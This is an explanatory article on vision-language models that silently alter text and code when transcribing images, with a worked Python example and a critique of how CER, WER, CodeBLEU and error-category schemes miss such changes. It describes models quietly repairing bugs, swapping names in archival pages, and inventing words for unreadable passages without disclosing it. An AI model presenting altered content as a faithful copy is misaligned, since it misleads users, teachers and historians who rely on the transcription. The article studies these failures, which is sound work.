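# Silent alteration of text and code by vision-language models transcribing images

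## How a vision-language model reads an image of code

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as input as well as text, and answers in text. Someone who gives it a screenshot of a program can ask for the code as text, for an explanation or for a repair, and all of these depend on the model getting the characters off the picture correctly. Transcription, in the strict sense, means copying the text in an image exactly as it appears, mistakes included. VLMs do not always manage it. Sometimes the copy differs from text that anyone could read in the image, and the model does not mention the difference. That is a silent alteration. (A model that adds "I changed `k - 1` to `k`" has altered the text too, but openly, and the reader can object.)

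Silent alterations come in four kinds. A misreading confuses similar shapes, such as the letter l and the digit 1. A rewriting replaces the written text with something more plausible. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the typo "prbolem", which a VLM will often return as "problem". An omission leaves out text, and an invention adds text that is not in the image. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, found all four when they had models transcribe 175 microfilmed pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship. Besides making ordinary recognition errors, the models dropped whole passages, corrected spelling, swapped one person's name for another's and added people to lists of names. Most of the swaps shown in the paper are in clearly legible parts of the page, so poor image quality does not explain them.

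### A five-line example

Suppose a screenshot shows this Python function (a made-up one), which its author wrote to add up the first `k` numbers in the list `xs`:

```
def window_sum(xs, k):
    total = 0
    for i in range(k - 1):
        total += xs[i]
    return total
```

The function has a bug. Python's `range(n)` counts from 0 to n − 1, so `range(k - 1)` stops one number early and should be `range(k)`. With `xs = [4, 7, 1, 9]` and `k = 3`, the function returns 11 instead of 12. A model might make any of the three copies below, which differ from the image only in the third and fourth lines.

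| | Third line | Fourth line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | `for i in range(k - 1):` | `total += xs[i]` | 11 |
| Copy A | `for i in range(k - 1):` | `total += xs[1]` | 14 |
| Copy B | `for i in range(k):` | `total += xs[i]` | 12 |
| Copy C | `window = xs[:k]` | `total = sum(window)` | 12 |

Copy A is a misreading. The letter `i` has become the digit `1`, so the function adds the second number in the list over and over. Copy B is a rewriting that repairs the bug. Its only change is the missing `- 1`, so it could be called an omission, but it counts as a rewriting because the resulting program is more plausible than the original. This classification rests on a guess about why `- 1` disappeared, which a single copy cannot confirm. Copy C is a larger rewriting. It replaces the loop with two different lines that do the same job as the repaired loop, so B and C return the same number for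 any `k` from zero up to the length of the list. Neither new line is in the image, but this is not an invention because they replace lines that are.

If the user now asks, "why is my sum wrong?", a model that has read copy B is working from a correct function. It may answer that the function is fine and the fault must be in the list or the value of `k`, which sends the user to search the wrong part of the program. Or it may return copy B as a tidied version, and the user runs it, gets 12, and still does not know what the mistake was. Copy A has a loop over `i` that never uses `i`, which may prompt someone to check it, but copy B is better code than the original and gives no reason to check.

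If a single model reads the screenshot and answers in the same conversation, the image is still among its inputs, so a pointed follow-up question may still reveal the missing `- 1`. But if one program transcribes the image and passes only the text to another, the second program can't find the bug because the transcription has removed it.

### Where images of code come from

Pasted screenshots are the obvious source of code images. OpenAI allows up to 1,500 images per request and bills them as tokens, according to its developer documentation. Tokens are the units, often a word or part of a word, in which a language model takes in and produces text.

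Programming videos are an older source of images of code. *CodeSCAN* (2024) sets out the usual steps for analysing them: split the video into frames and drop the duplicates, decide whether a frame shows code, draw a box around the code, and run text recognition inside the box. Another tool, ACE, also merges the snippets from several frames with the help of a statistical language model, according to the survey of earlier work in *Intelligent Semantic Matching (ISM) for Video Tutorial Search using Transformer Models* (2026), so cleaning up recognised code based on what code usually looks like is older than VLMs. By 2025 researchers were asking whether VLMs could take over the recognition step. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Optical Character Recognition in Dynamic Video Environments* (2025) compared Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o with conventional software on 1,477 video frames, some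 of them from code editors.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen also receive code as an image. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists understanding and operating graphical interfaces among the intended uses of Qwen3-VL, a widely used family of open models. The team added records of such interaction to the training data.

The last source is developers who deliberately turn existing code text into images, because an image can use fewer tokens. *Seeing Is Coding* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows a snippet of about 110 text tokens that still looks readable as an image of 27 tokens, a compression ratio (text tokens divided by image tokens) of roughly 4×. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on agents that repair real software projects, with the files they opened arriving as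 images. The savings level off quickly for short excerpts, and a ten-line window took 54 tokens at every nominal ratio from 2× upwards. At high ratios some of the code became hard to read. *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (2026) names exact identifiers and indentation as the details most at risk from heavy shrinking, and both determine what a Python program does.

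### From pixels to tokens

Vision-language models process all of these images in much the same way. Shi and colleagues describe the process in four stages, which the Qwen models also follow.

The image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. The model cuts the grid into square patches, typically 14 pixels on a side, regardless of where letters begin or end. A neural network called a visual encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that describes what the patch looks like in its surroundings, without identifying any letters.

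Next comes an adapter, which merges neighbouring patches to save space. In the common 2 × 2 version it joins the vectors of four adjacent patches, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, end to end and passes the result through a small network $f$:

$$u = f([a;\, b;\, c;\, d])$$

The output $u$ is one visual token, a vector of the same length as those that the language model uses for pieces of text. The user's question becomes text tokens in the ordinary way, and the model strings the two together into one sequence. From there on, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the Qwen2.5-VL models, the image vectors sit in the language model's context like the vector of any other token. (Qwen3-VL adds a refinement: it also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and feeds them into the first three layers of the language model.)

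Shi and colleagues first draw their code on a page of 2240 by 2240 pixels. A model with 14-pixel patches would divide this page into 2240 / 14 = 160 patches along each side, or 160 × 160 = 25,600 in total. Merging them two by two leaves 6,400 visual tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Shi and colleagues set the code in a 40-pixel font, so at this size a token covers about one letter, though a letter will often straddle two or more tokens.

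The number of tokens an image produces varies from model to model. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, which uses 16-pixel patches, according to the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 cuts the same image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Commercial services may also resize an image before they cut it up. OpenAI's cost calculator applies each model's resizing rules first, so a screenshot that is sharp on the user's monitor may be less sharp when it reaches the encoder.

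The Python files that Shi and colleagues asked models to transcribe averaged 473 text tokens, for 50 to 120 lines of code, so an image that takes 6,400 tokens a page saves no money. To reach a compression ratio of 1×, they have to shrink the page image until it takes no more than 473 visual tokens, and at 8× the budget is about 59. That is roughly one token per line for the shortest files and one for every two lines for the longest, so each token has to encode far more than one letter.

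Finally the model writes its answer, one token at a time. Writing $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer, $T_v$ for all the visual tokens and $T_{text}$ for the tokens of the question, the probability of a given answer is

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid T_v, T_{text}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\, T_v,\, T_{text})$$

Each new token depends on the image, the question and everything the model has written so far. This process does not include a step that compares the finished copy with the image, unless someone adds one.

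### Traditional OCR and the language prior

Optical character recognition (OCR) is much older than VLMs, and traditional OCR starts from the shapes of characters. *History of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (Smith, 2013) describes version 3.02 of Tesseract, one of the best-known OCR programs. Tesseract converts the page to black and white, finds the lines and words, and cuts each word into characters. It then compares small fragments of each character's outline with stored fragments of known characters and, roughly speaking, chooses the closest match.

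Tesseract also uses some information about what words look like. It adds up the distances for the characters in a word, giving more weight to characters with longer outlines, to get a rating $r$. It does this for several candidates, including the best reading by shape alone and the best reading in its dictionary. Each source $j$ of candidates has a weight $w_j$, and the program picks the candidate with the smallest product $w_j r_j$. A dictionary word can therefore beat a slightly better match by shape, so Lee and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that traditional systems have no language model to override the visual evidence. But the influence is small (Smith says that Tesseract does not rely heavily on it), and it is limited to words and short runs of words. Such a program can easily produce copy A, since Smith lists telling 1 from l among the standing difficulties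 of English text. It might even lose a minus sign. But it cannot repair a loop, because it has no representation of what loops are for.

The language half of a VLM has learned from enormous amounts of text and code which tokens tend to follow which. This learned expectation is called the language prior, and it exists before the model processes any images. The Qwen Team, for example, built Qwen3-VL on finished text models and trained only the adapter in the first stage of joint training. In the third line of the example, the model has written `for i in range(k` and needs the next token. The image supports a minus sign, but the prior presumably supports a closing bracket, because loops that run `k` times are more common than loops that run `k - 1` times, and because a function called `window_sum` with an argument `k` ought to add up `k` things. If the model writes the bracket, the result is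 copy B, and the tokens that follow will fit the bracket.

The prior is also a large part of why VLMs read well. Knowing which word would fit helps both people and machines read a smudged letter. On the Uruguayan pages, the best VLM that Gardella and colleagues tested got fewer than 2% of characters wrong on the median page, against almost 12% for Tesseract. Anyone who goes back to traditional OCR to avoid rewriting must accept much more garbled text, at least on pages like those.

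The same trade-off appeared early on with code. In *Handwritten Code Recognition for Pen-and-Paper CS Education*, Islam, Manning and colleagues (2024) wanted to digitise students' handwritten programs without correcting them, since a corrected program would give the student the answer. They called the unwanted repairs "logical fix hallucination" and tested for it on 11 programs with typical beginners' bugs. Four commercial OCR services repaired none of the bugs, but had character error rates between 30% and 65% across the wider collection of 55 programs. GPT-4V, an early VLM, lowered the error rate to 6% but made some repairs. The paper reports a repair rate of 5%, which is about half a program out of 11, so the test shows that these repairs happen but gives little evidence of how often.

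Their clearest case came from a different setup, in which a commercial OCR service read the photograph and GPT-4 then cleaned up the text under a strict instruction not to fix logical errors. A student testing for odd numbers had written `number / 2 != 0`, using the division sign instead of the remainder operator `%`. The OCR service misread the slash as a 1. GPT-4, which was not given the photograph, had to infer which operator the 1 stood for, and it wrote `%`.

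## How altered transcriptions are scored

An evaluator scores a transcription by comparing it with the reference text, the exact text in the image. Lee et al. and Shi et al. generate their images from text, so they already have the reference. For old documents, someone first has to produce a transcription that others will trust. Most scores then count the differences between the reference and the copy, and none of the common ones distinguishes a misread letter from a bug that the model fixed.

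### Counting edits

The basic quantity is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Let $r$ be the reference, $p$ the model's copy, and $d(i,j)$ the distance between the first $i$ characters of $r$ and the first $j$ characters of $p$. A program finds the distance by filling in a table:

$$d(i,j) = \min\{\, d(i-1,j) + 1,\;\; d(i,j-1) + 1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1) + [r_i \neq p_j] \,\}$$

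Each step deletes a character of the reference, inserts a new one, or pairs the two characters. Pairing adds 1 to the distance if they differ and nothing if they match. The table starts from $d(i,0) = i$ and $d(0,j) = j$, and its last cell is the distance between the full strings.

The character error rate (CER) divides this distance by the length of the reference:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

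Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and $N$ is the number of characters in the reference. The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula with words in place of characters, so a word with one wrong letter counts as much as a completely different word. Both rates can exceed 100% because a model can insert any amount of text.

Alongside WER, Lee and colleagues report the edit-distance similarity (EDS), which always lies between 0 and 1:

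$$\text{EDS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein}(r, p)}{\max(|r|, |p|)}$$

(For code completion, Shi and colleagues use a score with nearly the same name, but they count tokens instead of characters, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

Programs with similar CERs can have very different WERs. On the Uruguayan pages, Gardella and colleagues measured a median CER of 5.7% for DocTR, a traditional OCR program, and 6.0% for PaddleOCR-VL 1.5, a small VLM built for documents. But DocTR's median WER was 25% and the VLM's was 15%, probably because DocTR's errors are single letters scattered over many words, while the VLM's errors bunch together in fewer words. Scattered errors mostly produce non-words, which a reader will notice. So the errors in a VLM's transcription may well be harder to spot, even when its WER is lower.

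### Scoring the five-line example

The `window_sum` function in the image has 103 characters, including indentation and line breaks. It has 17 words, counting anything between spaces or line breaks as a word (so `range(k` is one word and `-` is another). The table below shows the scores for the three copies from the earlier example, the misread index (A), the repaired loop (B) and the replaced loop (C), including some measures introduced later.

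| | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CER | 1/103 = 1.0% | 4/103 = 3.9% | 34/103 = 33% |
| WER | 1/17 = 5.9% | 3/17 = 18% | 8/17 = 47% |
| EDS | 99% | 96% | 67% |
| Exact match | no | no | no |
| Token error | yes | yes | yes |
| Line error | no | no | yes |
| Block error | no | no | no |
| Critical words kept | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Passes a test that expects 12 | no | yes | yes |

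Copy B loses four characters: the minus sign, the 1 and two spaces. Copy C replaces 45 characters with 39 others, but its distance is only 34 because the alignment with the fewest edits matches spaces, the word `total` and a few letters that happen to be in the same order.

These percentages look large only because the function is short. In a file of 3,500 characters, the repair in copy B would still take four edits, but the CER would be about 0.1%, the same as for four missing full stops in the comments.

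Exact match is the share of samples that a model copies without any difference. It does catch copy B, in a file of any length. But it counts a file with one wrong quotation mark and a file full of made-up code as equal failures, so a low score doesn't show whether a model makes trivial slips or rewrites code. The score also falls quickly as files get longer. If a model got each token wrong with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, it would copy a file of 473 tokens (the average in the transcription test by Shi and colleagues) perfectly 62% of the time. At 1% per token, it would do so less than 1% of the time.

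Shi and colleagues also report CodeBLEU, a score designed for code that a model has generated. It is a weighted average of four parts, usually with equal weights:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{w} + \gamma\,M_{\text{syntax}} + \delta\,M_{\text{data}}$$

CodeBLEU combines four scores. The first is BLEU, a metric from machine translation, which measures how many of the copy's runs of one to four tokens also occur in the reference and penalises copies that are too short. The second is the same calculation with more weight on keywords such as `for` and `return`. The third is the share of subtrees in the reference's syntax tree that also occur in the copy's. The fourth compares data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others.

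The last two parts ignore variable names. This makes sense for generated code, where a correct program with different names is just as good. In a transcription it is a flaw, because a model can change a name throughout the file without lowering half of the score, even though every other file that uses the old name will now fail. Like CER, CodeBLEU also averages over the whole text, so a small repair in a long file hardly changes the score.

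Tests are the usual way to judge generated code, but a transcription that fixes a bug in the original can pass tests that an accurate one fails. A test of `window_sum([4, 7, 1, 9], 3)` would expect 12. Copies B and C pass it, but a perfect transcription returns 11 and fails. Ranking models by the share of transcribed programs that pass their tests would therefore put a model that silently repairs bugs above one that copies them.

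An evaluator could instead run the original and the copy on the same inputs and require the same outputs, bugs included. This test would expose copy B at `k = 3`, though not at `k = 0`, where both versions return 0. It would also pass a copy with every variable inside the function renamed.

### Sorting errors by size

Since a single percentage mixes all errors together, some researchers sort them first. The scheme that Shi and colleagues use for code has three levels:

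- A token error is a token, other than white space, that differs from the reference.
- A line error is a line in which at least 50% of the tokens differ.
- A block error is a run of three or more consecutive line errors.

Each level is scored by prevalence, the percentage of samples with at least one error at that level. The three percentages do not add up to 100 because the levels overlap, and a file with a block error normally has line and token errors too. Prevalence also does not reflect how many errors a file contains, so a file with one confused character counts the same as a file with fifty.

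The third line of `window_sum` has ten tokens: `for`, `i`, `in`, `range`, `(`, `k`, `-`, `1`, `)` and `:`. Copy B drops two of them, or 20%, which counts as a token error but not a line or block error. This puts it in the same class as copy A, and the paper's examples of token errors are slips such as confusing 1 with l or losing a punctuation mark. Copy C replaces the entire loop but has only two line errors in a row, one fewer than a block error requires.

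The 50% threshold also makes line-level classification depend on line length. `return total` has only two tokens, so misreading it as `return tota1` counts as a line error, while the repair that changes what the function returns does not. The scheme sorts errors by how much text they cover, which doesn't separate rewritings from misreadings because a rewriting can be any size.

Shi and colleagues also do not explain how they pair the lines of the copy with the lines of the reference, which can affect the score. Suppose a model leaves out the second line of the function, `total = 0`, and copies the rest perfectly. If the scoring program pairs lines by number, it compares `for i in range(k - 1):` with `total = 0`, then `total += xs[i]` with the `for` line, and so on. Almost no lines match, so the program counts the one dropped line as a block error. If the program first aligns the two texts,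 as tools for comparing file versions do, it finds a single missing line and no block error.

The difference affects how to read the results, because Shi and colleagues take frequent block errors as a sign that a model has begun to hallucinate code instead of transcribing it. That is plausible for heavily shrunken images, but unless their program aligned the lines, some of the blocks counted as errors could be accurate copies with a line missing.

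### Sorting errors by kind

The scheme that Lee and colleagues use for prose comes closer to separating rewriting from misreading. They alter some of the words on a page before drawing it, for instance by scrambling the inner letters of "standard" to get "sdanartd". Then they take the altered words that a model got wrong and sort the model's answers into four groups:

- Rewritten: the answer is the original word, "standard".
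- Close: the answer is within an edit distance of 2 of the altered word, as with "sdanarld".
- Moderate: the answer is further off but still shares at least half of its characters with the altered word.
- Wrong: the answer is unrelated to either form.

The first test must take priority because the groups can overlap. "Problem" is only two edits from "prbolem", so it would count as close by distance alone.

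The four shares are percentages of the errors and add up to 100%, though the paper sometimes describes them as shares of all altered words. The two measures differ greatly. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, got only about 3% of the scrambled words wrong, and 27% of those errors were rewritings, so it rewrote fewer than one in a hundred scrambled words.

An answer counts as rewritten only if it matches the original text exactly. This strict standard makes the category convincing, since a model is very unlikely to turn "sdanartd" into "standard" by confusing letter shapes. But it misses cases where a model corrects a scrambled word to a different real word. The evaluator must also know what the text was before it was altered. To apply the scheme to code, the evaluator would plant a bug in a working function and check whether the copy matches the working version. Copy B would then count as rewritten,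 but Copy C, which is rewritten more thoroughly, would not, because it matches neither version.

*Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a study of Ancient Greek editions, aligns the model's output with the reference using difflib, a standard Python tool for comparing sequences, and labels each character in the output as correct, substituted or overgenerated. It also separates perceptual errors from lexical ones, which roughly corresponds to separating misreading from rewriting. Because the labels apply only to the output, they cannot record what the model left out. For example, every character of copy B has a match in the reference, so all of them would be labelled "correct".

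### Low error rates and invented names

Gardella and colleagues report the clearest case of good scores alongside altered content. They explicitly instructed the models to preserve spelling, punctuation, dates and numbers, not to correct or expand abbreviations, not to invent missing text, and to mark unreadable text. Some of the specialised models accept only their own fixed instruction, so they ran with that instead. The best model, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode, reached a median character error rate (CER) of 1.7%.

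The models did not correct spelling consistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" (for "permanentes"). A historian therefore cannot assume either that the copy keeps the original spelling or that the model has corrected every error. Surya, a VLM specialised in OCR, corrected less Spanish than the others but tended to output English words where the image was ambiguous. DocTR did not seem to correct spelling at all, though it added ordinary recognition errors.

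One patch of a page had no recoverable text. Most of the VLMs wrote plausible words there instead of the marker for unreadable text, and different models wrote different words. If the words had come from the image, the models should have agreed more. The swaps in legible text, which involved countries as well as people, left sentences that made sense but stated a different fact.

Such changes barely affect the scores. On a page of 2,000 characters, replacing the surname García with Gómez takes five edits and adds 0.25 percentage points to the CER. A CER of 1.7% on that page means 34 edits, which is enough for six such replacements, but the same score could come entirely from lost accents and commas. Gardella and colleagues show that low error rates and invented content occur together, but not how often a page with a low CER contains an invented name, because they give examples without counting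 them.

Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had the best median CER, but its mean was 11.2%, slightly worse than DocTR's 10.2%, because it was very accurate on most pages and failed badly on a few. Besides skipping passages, models sometimes got stuck repeating text, often at a long row of dots. Failures like these dominate the mean and are easy to notice, but the swapped names are in pages that look fine on either average.

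### Critical tokens

One remedy is to score the important parts of a text separately. Gardella and colleagues propose marking names, dates and identifiers in the reference and checking each of them. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) select important words automatically. They rendered the documents and data that AI assistants receive from their tools as images, had ten VLMs transcribe up to 60 of these pages each, and calculated word accuracy (1 − WER) and critical-word accuracy. The second score covers only words that contain a digit, an @ or the characters ://, and it requires every byte to be right. This rule picks out many amounts, account numbers, email addresses and web addresses.

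The two scores can differ considerably. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 99.4% of all words right but only 92.7% of the critical ones. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 99.7% and 97.3%. All ten models scored 100% on both when they were given the same content as text and had to repeat it, so the errors came from reading the image. Many of the errors were in long runs of digits. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, dropped one zero from the account number US133000000121212121212. A language prior helps little with such a number because no digit is much more plausible than another. The models did better on email addresses, getting 906 of 914 right.

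Zhang and colleagues call their selection a heuristic, and it is a weak one for code. In `window_sum`, the only critical words are the `0` in the second line and the `1):` in the third. Copy A keeps both and scores 100% despite misreading an index, because that index is a letter in the reference and so isn't a critical word. Copy B loses the `1):` and scores 50%, but only because its repair happened to change a critical word. If the original bug had been `range(k - j)`, the repair would not have changed one. A useful selection for code would have to include operators, names and indentation, which make up most of the program.

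### What normalisation removes

Before computing a score, evaluators usually normalise the transcription and the reference text by removing differences they do not want to count. For example, a model may wrap its answer in Markdown or put two spaces where the page has one, and neither is much evidence of how well it reads. But each clean-up step relies on an assumption about which differences matter, and assumptions that suit prose can be wrong for code.

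Gardella and colleagues keep capital letters, accents, punctuation and line breaks, but they collapse repeated spaces and trim the spaces at the start and end of every line. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which statements belong to a loop. Suppose a fourth copy of the example moves the last line in by four spaces:

```
def window_sum(xs, k):
    total = 0
    for i in range(k - 1):
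        total += xs[i]
        return total
```

The function now returns during the first pass through the loop, so it gives 4 instead of 11. The raw CER is 4/103, the same as for copy B. Trimming the lines first brings the CER to zero. WER is zero even without trimming, because splitting a text into words discards the spaces.

Zhang and colleagues point out that editing code requires exact indentation, and they wrote a renderer to preserve it in their images. Yet they collapse all spaces and line breaks before computing word accuracy, including for pages of source code, so a model could lose every indent on those pages and still score 100%.

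Lee and colleagues also remove "special characters", without listing which ones. This does little harm to web text, and their study does not cover code. A similar filter that removed `+` and `=` from a program would make `total += xs[i]` and `total = xs[i]` identical, although the second version keeps only the last number it reads, so the function returns 7. An evaluator who wants to ignore Markdown can strip the fence around a code block and leave the code inside unchanged.

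### Why the reference must contain the mistakes

All of these scores require a reference with the same mistakes as the image. If the image shows "sdanartd" but the reference has the original word, "standard", a faithful copy counts as an error and a corrected one counts as perfect. Lee and colleagues therefore use the altered text as the reference. Likewise, if the code were scored against a corrected `window_sum`, copy B would have a CER of zero and a perfect transcription of the image would have a CER of about 4%.

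Benchmarks of clean text cannot reveal rewriting, whatever scoring formula they use. A model that rewrites returns the most plausible version of a text instead of the version in the image. In a clean text these versions are the same, so the model gets the same score as one that transcribes faithfully. The two models' outputs differ only where the image contains something improbable.

Lee and colleagues measured the same error rate for Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B on clean English pages, 0.35% of words. On pages with scrambled words, Gemini-3-Flash got 0.6% of those words wrong and Qwen3.5-4B got 3.0% wrong, a fivefold difference that could not have been predicted from the clean scores.

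Ordinary source code is a clean text in this sense, or close to it. For their transcription test, Shi and colleagues took 100 Python files from GitHub repositories created after 1 August 2025, later than the training data of all the models they tested, so no model could have remembered the files. The test does not measure whether models repair bugs, because nobody planted any, and published code that at least ten people have starred probably has few obvious ones. Measuring repairs requires programs with known bugs, like the 11 student programs on which Islam, Manning and colleagues counted repairs.

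## Errors models make when transcribing code

Shi and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how VLMs copy code. To see what a model loses when it receives code as a shrunken image instead of text, they asked seven models to transcribe such images and compared the results with the original files.

The study used one randomly chosen file of 50 to 120 lines from each of 100 new GitHub repositories. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, and two models with public weights, Qwen3-VL (235 billion parameters) and GLM-4.6V (108 billion). All came out between June and December 2025, so newer models may do better. The instruction was "Transcribe the code in the image exactly".

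The images showed black monospaced text on a white background, without syntax highlighting. Shi and colleagues tested each file at compression ratios of 1×, 2×, 4× and 8×, and averaged the results over five runs. They left the sampling settings at each provider's default, which usually means that a model picks at random among the more likely next tokens. A few of the errors may therefore come from this randomness rather than from misreading the image.

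No model can have memorised files from new repositories, but by late 2025 AI tools had probably helped to write much of the code in them. Such code should be easier for a model to predict than a beginner's homework or a twenty-year-old script, so error rates could well be higher on more unusual code.

### Errors at each compression ratio

Shi and colleagues plotted the results as curves and described them in words but did not list the percentages, so the order in which the errors appear is clearer than their exact rates.

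At 1× compression, most models already made token errors. Gemini 3 Pro produced perfect copies most often and had the lowest character error rate, followed by Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1. Token errors became more common as the images shrank. Line errors stayed roughly level from 1× to 4×, then rose sharply at 8× for most models. At high compression, block errors (three or more badly wrong lines in a row) dominated in the weaker models.

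The two Gemini 3 models rarely made block errors even at 8×, and their CodeBLEU scores stayed high, though they may still have changed variable names. The other models copied reasonably well up to 4× but much worse at 8×, a pattern Shi and colleagues call a "performance cliff".

However, a boxed summary of the same results puts line errors earlier, at 2× to 4×, and block errors at 4× to 8×. This conflicts with the paper's statement that line errors were stable up to 4×. The discrepancy affects how the block errors should be interpreted.

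The readability of the images also matters. At the font size used, 54 lines fit on a 2240-pixel page, so most files need two pages. An average file has a budget of 473 visual tokens at 1×. If the pages stay square and each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, as in Qwen2.5-VL, each page shrinks to about 430 pixels a side, and a line of code is just under 8 pixels tall. A line is about 5 pixels tall at 2×, about 4 at 4×, and less than 3 at 8×.

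Nobody can read text in lines 3 pixels tall, so on these assumptions most of the errors at 8× are not silent alterations in the strict sense. They are more like the words that VLMs made up for the unreadable patch in the Uruguayan archive. The 8× results matter to developers who shrink code to save tokens. The 1× results are more relevant to someone who pastes an ordinary screenshot, though even there the letters were probably smaller than on most screens.

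This makes the Gemini 3 results at 8× surprising. Shi and colleagues suggest that Google trained these models with more emphasis on reading documents, but they did not test this. The models may also have received more pixels. In Google's Gemma 3, a visual token covers 56 by 56 pixels, so the same number of tokens allows lines of text twice as tall. If Gemini's tokens are that large and Shi and colleagues sized the images separately for each model, then Gemini's 8× images were as sharp as the 2× images for a model like Qwen2.5-VL.

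### Are block errors hallucinations?

A block error is a run of several consecutive lines that differ from the reference. Shi and colleagues interpret these errors as a sign that the weaker models have begun "hallucinating" code instead of transcribing it, but the mismatch alone does not establish the cause.

The ranking of error types by how many files they affect is weak evidence for their interpretation, because the definitions partly guarantee it. The levels overlap, so block errors can't affect more files than line errors, and line errors can't affect more files than token errors.

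A simple calculation shows how far misreading alone could go. Suppose a file has 85 lines of six tokens each, and a model misreads every token with the same probability, independently of the others. The model never invents, skips or moves anything. The expected share of files with each type of error is then:

| Chance of misreading a token | Token error | Line error | Block error |
|---|---|---|---|
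| 1% | 99% | 0.2% | below 0.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 74% | below 0.1% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 66% |

Token errors appear first, then line errors, and then, quite suddenly, block errors. The boxed summary lists them in this order, and the progression requires no hallucination.

In this calculation, though, nearly every file has a line error long before block errors become common. Shi and colleagues write in their main text that line errors stayed level up to 4× and then rose together with block errors at 8×. If that is right, scattered misreadings are a poor explanation, and whole passages must have gone wrong at once. The calculation can't settle the matter, because files also differ in difficulty, which would make errors cluster in the hardest ones. The percentages behind the curves would allow a better test.

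Even when a whole passage goes wrong, the model may not have made anything up. Suppose an image shows this program:

```
import csv

def load_scores(path):
    scores = {}
    for name, value in csv.reader(open(path)):
        scores[name] = int(value)
    return scores
```

Three quite different copies could trigger the rule for block errors, depending on how the scoring program matches lines:

| | What the model does | Block error if the program aligns the lines | Block error if it pairs them by number |
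|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | adds `if path is None:`, `print("No file given")` and `return scores` after line 4 | yes | yes |
| Omission | leaves out lines 4 to 6 | yes | yes |
| Misalignment | leaves out the blank line 2 | no | yes |

The table assumes that a line without a counterpart counts as an error. Only the invention is a hallucination. The copy with the omission contains only what is in the image, and the user will probably notice the problem because Python will stop with an error when `scores` no longer exists. The misaligned copy has every visible character right and works exactly like the original. A model that cannot read some lines may also replace them with others, which would again count as a block error.

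Models easily drop or add a blank line, so block errors should have been common even at 1× if the scoring program had paired lines by number. The order that Shi and colleagues report suggests they were not. This is indirect evidence that the program aligned the lines. If it did, misalignment explains few of the block errors, but omission could still explain them.

Their data could probably distinguish omitted lines from invented ones if the edit counts behind the character error rate were reported separately, since omitted lines show up mainly as deletions and invented lines as insertions and substitutions. The five repeated runs also help identify guesses, because a model's output will often change between runs when it is guessing at unreadable lines but should mostly stay the same when it is reading them.

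The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* shows how much such sorting can change a result. The consortium, which works on accessible publishing, had Gemini convert a long PDF and compared about 70,000 words of the output with the text Adobe Acrobat exported from the same file. The two versions differed in 3.34% of words. When the consortium sorted the differences, it found that the model was right in most cases and the PDF's hidden text was faulty. In about 478 of these, a hyphen from a line break had stayed inside a word ("estab-lished"). Shi and colleagues avoid this problem because they rendered their images from the reference text, but anyone who scores screenshots against text from another source could run into it.

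Their interpretation is probably right for some of the block errors at 8×. A model that cannot read a passage has to skip it, mark it as unreadable or write something in its place. The instruction did not mention unreadable text. But the share of files with block errors is at best an upper limit on the share with long invented passages.

### Handwritten student programs

A student's handwritten program may be legible but wrong, and the teacher needs to see the mistake. Suppose a student hands in the `window_sum` function from the first example, and the teacher digitises it with a VLM and runs it. If the model repairs `range(k - 1)`, the program passes and the student never learns about the bug. If the model instead misreads an index, a correct program may fail, but the student will probably complain about the lost marks and someone will check the paper. Students rarely report marks they should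 not have received, so repairs are less likely to be noticed.

Islam, Manning and colleagues addressed this problem in 2024 with two sets of photographs. The larger set has 44 correct programs that 40 students wrote for Code in Place, a free online Python course. The smaller set, used to test for unwanted repairs, has 11 programs with bugs. The researchers wrote most of these 11 programs themselves. The bugs include loops that run one step too many or too few, wrong arithmetic, faulty control flow and variables used outside their scope.

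Each of the 11 programs comes with a correct transcription and a description of its bug. Islam and colleagues count a "logical fix" when a method corrects the student's logic, which separates repairs from ordinary misreadings. They deliberately left out syntax errors, such as a missing colon or a misspelled variable name, because a teacher might just show the student how to correct those. A model that silently adds a missing colon therefore alters the text without making a logical fix under this definition.

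The small number of programs limits what the test can show. The four commercial OCR services repaired none of the 11 bugs, but a method that repaired 20% of such bugs would still have a 9% chance of repairing none of them.

Islam and colleagues define their error rate against a reference text, which they describe as what the students "actually meant to write". If a student's pen slipped, a transcription that corrected the slip would score better against that reference than a faithful one. This may just be loose wording, since elsewhere they describe the reference as what the OCR should produce. For grading, the reference should match what is on the student's page.

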